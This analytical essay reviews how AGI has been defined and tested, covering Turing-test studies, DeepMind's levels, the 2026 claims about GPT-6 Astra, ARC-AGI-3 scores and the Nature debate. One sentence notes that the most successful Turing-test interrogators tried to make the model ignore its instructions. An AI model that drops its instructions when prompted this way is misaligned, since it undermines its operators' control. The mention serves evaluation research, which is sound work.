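| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A program indistinguishable from a person would score 50 percent, but so would any program if the interrogators were guessing. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this. The interrogators usually recognised ELIZA, so they were not simply guessing. GPT-4.5 with the persona scored significantly above 50 percent in both groups, which means the interrogators noticed some difference between it and the real people but drew the wrong conclusion.

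Turing's 1950 forecast was easier to meet, because it required the machine to fool the interrogator only 30 percent of the time. Both models met it overall even without the persona, about 25 years later than he expected.

The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The reasons they gave most often for their choices were a witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on what a witness did not know, since a person is more likely than a language model not to know something. The persona therefore made GPT-4.5 more convincing without making it more capable, much as Turing thought deliberate arithmetic mistakes would help a machine. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game directly tests how humanlike a machine seems, not how intelligent it is.

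The result does not refute French, because five minutes of chat is not a thorough test and no interrogator came prepared with ratings of invented words. The most successful interrogators said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to make it ignore its instructions. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. Any of these changes would bring the experiment closer to the "no questions barred" version that Turing thought in 1952 was at least a century away.

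### Levels of AGI

The imitation game penalises a machine for being unlike a person, even where the machine is better. Researchers at Google DeepMind wanted a standard without this drawback. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and draws six principles from them, including that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. The paper also treats AGI as a series of stages instead of a single threshold. It rates systems by how they compare with people, with separate ratings for narrow and general systems.

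An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one the 90th, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program, counted as a narrow virtuoso. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates the general systems of about 2024 as only emerging.

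As *Defining AI Agents* reports, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that this scale allows only two degrees of generality, "narrow" and "general", and proposed five. The objection matters for a system like Clerk, which does several quite different jobs but perhaps cannot teach a class, because the scale can only class it as narrow or general.

The levels are also difficult to apply because test results rarely show how a system compares with skilled adults. A score of 70 percent does not put a system at any level unless someone knows how skilled adults do on the same questions. Morris and colleagues proposed the scale without a set of tests, so in practice people have used their own judgement to place systems on it.

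### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, and *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

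The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consulting firm Forrester disagreed in an article titled *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, complaining that critics, including Marcus, were raising the standard towards superintelligence. In his reply, Marcus had referred to ten tasks from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a book of Pulitzer quality and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Forrester has a point, because almost nobody could do eight of them. The bet is a reasonable test of whether a machine exceeds human abilities, but a machine could fail it and still be more capable than most people at most things.

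The AGI Society, which grew out of Goertzel and Wang's group, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The paper could cite imitation game results only from earlier GPT models.

Astra's other results show uneven abilities. It scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. Without matching scores for skilled adults, these results do not establish which of DeepMind's levels it reached. Nilsson's employment test, which the AGI Society also lists, would require comparing it with the people who do each job.

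The AGI Society also warned against giving one system credit for another's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how liquids and gases flow. OpenAI said Astra had only put the proof into a form that a computer could check. If AGI means a single machine with broad ability, the proof is evidence about the internal model rather than Astra.

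### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Astra also took ARC-AGI-3, a test with both unfamiliar problems and a careful human comparison. It is the third in the series of puzzle tests that began with François Chollet's ARC. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Chollet had argued in 2019 that developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough training data, so high scores on familiar problems are weak evidence of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3 therefore consists of small turn-based games without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

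About 500 members of the public tried the games before the test opened, and people solved all of them. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. This leaves out anyone who gave up, so the baseline is a little harder to beat than an ordinary person's performance.

Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for Astra, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference comes mainly from what the model could remember:

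- In the standard set-up, which scored 62.7 percent, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write down. Every company's model gets the same simple interface.
- In the other set-up, which scored 99.9 percent, Astra also kept its earlier reasoning, which the testers could not see, and condensed long histories to save space. These are features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that keeping earlier reasoning and condensing the history greatly improved the results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the 
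newer model, gave only the higher figure for Astra.

Both scores are correct, but the higher one is probably the fairer comparison with people, who do not lose their train of thought after every move. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own notes.

Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels when its earlier reasoning was available to it. By that measure, it learned at least as efficiently as people. It was much less efficient than people in its use of energy or money. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a person's brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, while the run that scored 99.9 percent cost almost $19,000.

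ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove this, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of ordinary life. Michie's errand to the tobacconist would still be a different kind of test. But the result is good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat solutions to problems they have already seen.

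### Scores for human abilities

Other researchers started from what psychologists know about people and asked which human abilities a machine still lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues scored machines out of 10 on each of the ten abilities in their definition and called the total an "AGI score". A score of 100 means the machine matches a well-educated adult on everything they tested.

| Ability (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
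|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4's score of 27 looks low given that other researchers had concluded in 2023 that it showed "sparks" of AGI. Krakauer recounts that they pointed to its ability to solve new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues give most of their marks for other abilities, including seeing, hearing and remembering. The two groups largely agreed about what GPT-4 could do but differed on which abilities a general intelligence needs.

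The GPT-5 scores date from October 2025 and are not direct evidence about Astra. They also depend on the graders, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and examples instead of a fixed set of questions, and invite people to make their own estimates.

The zero for storing long-term memories means that the model could not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system without this ability can be generally intelligent, and objects that under equal weights it loses only 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, comparing the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power and warning that a machine with a total of 90 could still have a kind of amnesia. But their total adds the ten scores, so a weak one does not limit the rest. Taking the lowest score instead would give both GPT-4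 and GPT-5 a 0 and hide the great progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing the separate scores along with the total.

In DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues score machines separately on ten faculties and do not calculate a total. Eight of the faculties are basic, including attention, learning, memory and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. A tester gives the same tasks to a machine and a large sample of adults, then works out what percentage of the adults the machine beats in each faculty. A machine below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some tasks that most people can do.

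Burnell and colleagues describe a machine above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the people. This understates how demanding the standard is, because few people are above the median in everything. If scores follow a bell curve and any two faculties correlate at 0.5, the share of people above the median in all *n* faculties is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in 11 for ten faculties. If the scores did not correlate at all, it would be one in 1,024. A machine could therefore fail this standard while having a better set of abilities than most people in the sample.

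Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with imaginary systems and do not score any real ones. They think existing tests are not good enough, particularly for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### Process or only breadth?

Both schemes take their categories from psychology, but use them mainly to set how wide a range of tasks a machine must cover. For the most part, they do not require the machine to think as people do. A test of process would compare the machine's steps, timing and mistakes with a person's, as Newell and Simon did with the General Problem Solver. Mirror, the imaginary model of one student's reasoning about river crossings, would score close to zero on both schemes because it can do nothing else.

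Hendrycks and colleagues do come closer to setting a process requirement. They object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to make up for the lack of another. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread the whole record of a project each time it starts work, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search the internet. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools of this kind. If Clerk kept a searchable file of everything its clients had told it, it could do well on Burnell and colleagues' memory tests but poorly on those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

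Hendrycks and colleagues object mainly on practical grounds. They say rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a task lasts days or weeks. If so, a long enough task would reveal the weakness, and nobody would need to ask how the system remembers. A ban on workarounds makes a difference only when the workaround succeeds, and in that case it is a rule about how the system performs the task.

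*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that tests psychologists designed for people may measure something else in a machine. When a person repeats a list of digits, the examiner learns how much they can hold in mind. A language model usually has the list in the text it is processing, so the same task may mainly show whether it can copy. Decades of research on how well a test works for people cannot settle whether it measures the same ability in machines.

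Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose a scale based on how a system works. Its levels depend on whether the system has five features of organisation, such as combining information from several senses and revising what it knows without retraining. They admit that even the top level may not be enough for what they call true intelligence.

Walter Quattrociocchi and his colleagues compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers. This shows that the models were not human-like at this task and also that they had a gap in capability, because judging sources well includes knowing when the evidence is too weak.

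### The argument in *Nature*

Seven months before Astra, in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answered yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The group included two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They started from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that no single test could establish this, but that people do not need one to recognise intelligence in each other, because they infer it from conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head.

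Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes the three levels of evidence that the researchers considered. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Johnson reports that the researchers found the first two levels already met and did not think general intelligence required the third.

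Chen and colleagues also answered objections, several of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and its readers quote. They accepted that language models rarely act unless asked, but said the same was true of the Oracle of Delphi. They argued that a body is not necessary, since the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They did not see it as a problem that models need far more examples than children do, because a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a year.

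The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied in a comment on Daily Nous that a big enough table of ready-made answers could also do every task on a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. This is essentially Block's argument. Maudlin added that we infer that other people are intelligent partly because we know that they are people and have brains like ours. He compared this to recognising fruit in a grocery, where a quick look is enough until you learn that somebody has been making imitations and you have to check more carefully.

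Maudlin is right that using everything one knows is reasonable. But the table shows only that good answers do not guarantee intelligence, and language models are nothing like the table. He said language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good outputs without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent. To show that they are, he would need an account of which processes count as intelligent, and he agreed that nobody yet understands the processes people use.

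In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the two cases differ because engineers know how language models work. The models produce text by statistical prediction, and this explains their behaviour without assuming that they are intelligent. He would accept a claim of AGI only if a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it did. No machine could meet this condition if its makers understood it completely. But explaining how something works does not show that it is unintelligent. If it did, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

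Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus made the best case that Chen and colleagues were wrong about the facts. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argued that high test scores do not establish the flexibility and reliability that general intelligence requires. For example, models that do well on medical tests can become unstable when the cases change slightly. They also cited economic studies in which AI could reliably do only a small part of most jobs, and few companies reported a substantial return from it.

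Some of this evidence was already old when they used it, and the studies of jobs date from 2023. They also dismissed AI's successes in mathematics as quick recombinations of existing techniques applied to isolated problems. That view became harder to defend in July, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that at least one model can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. Their point about reliability in everyday work is stronger, because neither result addresses it.

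Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse others of weakening the original meaning of AGI, including by redefining it in economic terms. The history doesn't support this accusation, because the earliest known definition, Gubrud's, was about replacing people in industrial and military work.

Other critics objected to the definition. Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and colleagues defined general intelligence by what humans can do, and then called it anthropocentric to require a body. If controlling one's movements is a cognitive task, a system that only produces text cannot do it. Chen and colleagues could reply that their definition requires only "almost all" tasks, but then someone has to decide which ones a machine may leave out. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the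 question in Chen and colleagues' title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about definitions

Many of these disagreements combine a question that an experiment could answer with one that it could not.

| Question of fact | Choice of definition |
|---|---|
| Would expert interrogators with an hour and French's questions still mistake the machine for a person? | Does intelligence require resembling a person in conversation? |
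| How well does Astra play new games with and without its earlier reasoning? | Which set-up should count? |
| Can a system use what it learned last month? | Does a searchable file count as memory? |
| How reliably does a system do a real job over several weeks? | Which jobs, and which workers, set the standard? |
| Do models weigh evidence as people do? | Does it matter if they reach equally good conclusions? |

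*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that different definitions explain some of the disagreement among experts about when AGI will arrive. But much of the disagreement remains among people who share a definition and have the same information.

New results can't settle everything. A reader who accepts Chen and colleagues' definition can ask whether models really do almost all the tasks it covers, and a failure in ordinary work would be evidence that they don't. For someone who agrees with Block that the internal process matters, even a perfect record would leave the question open. Huang's statement can't be tested by either standard because he did not say what he meant by AGI.
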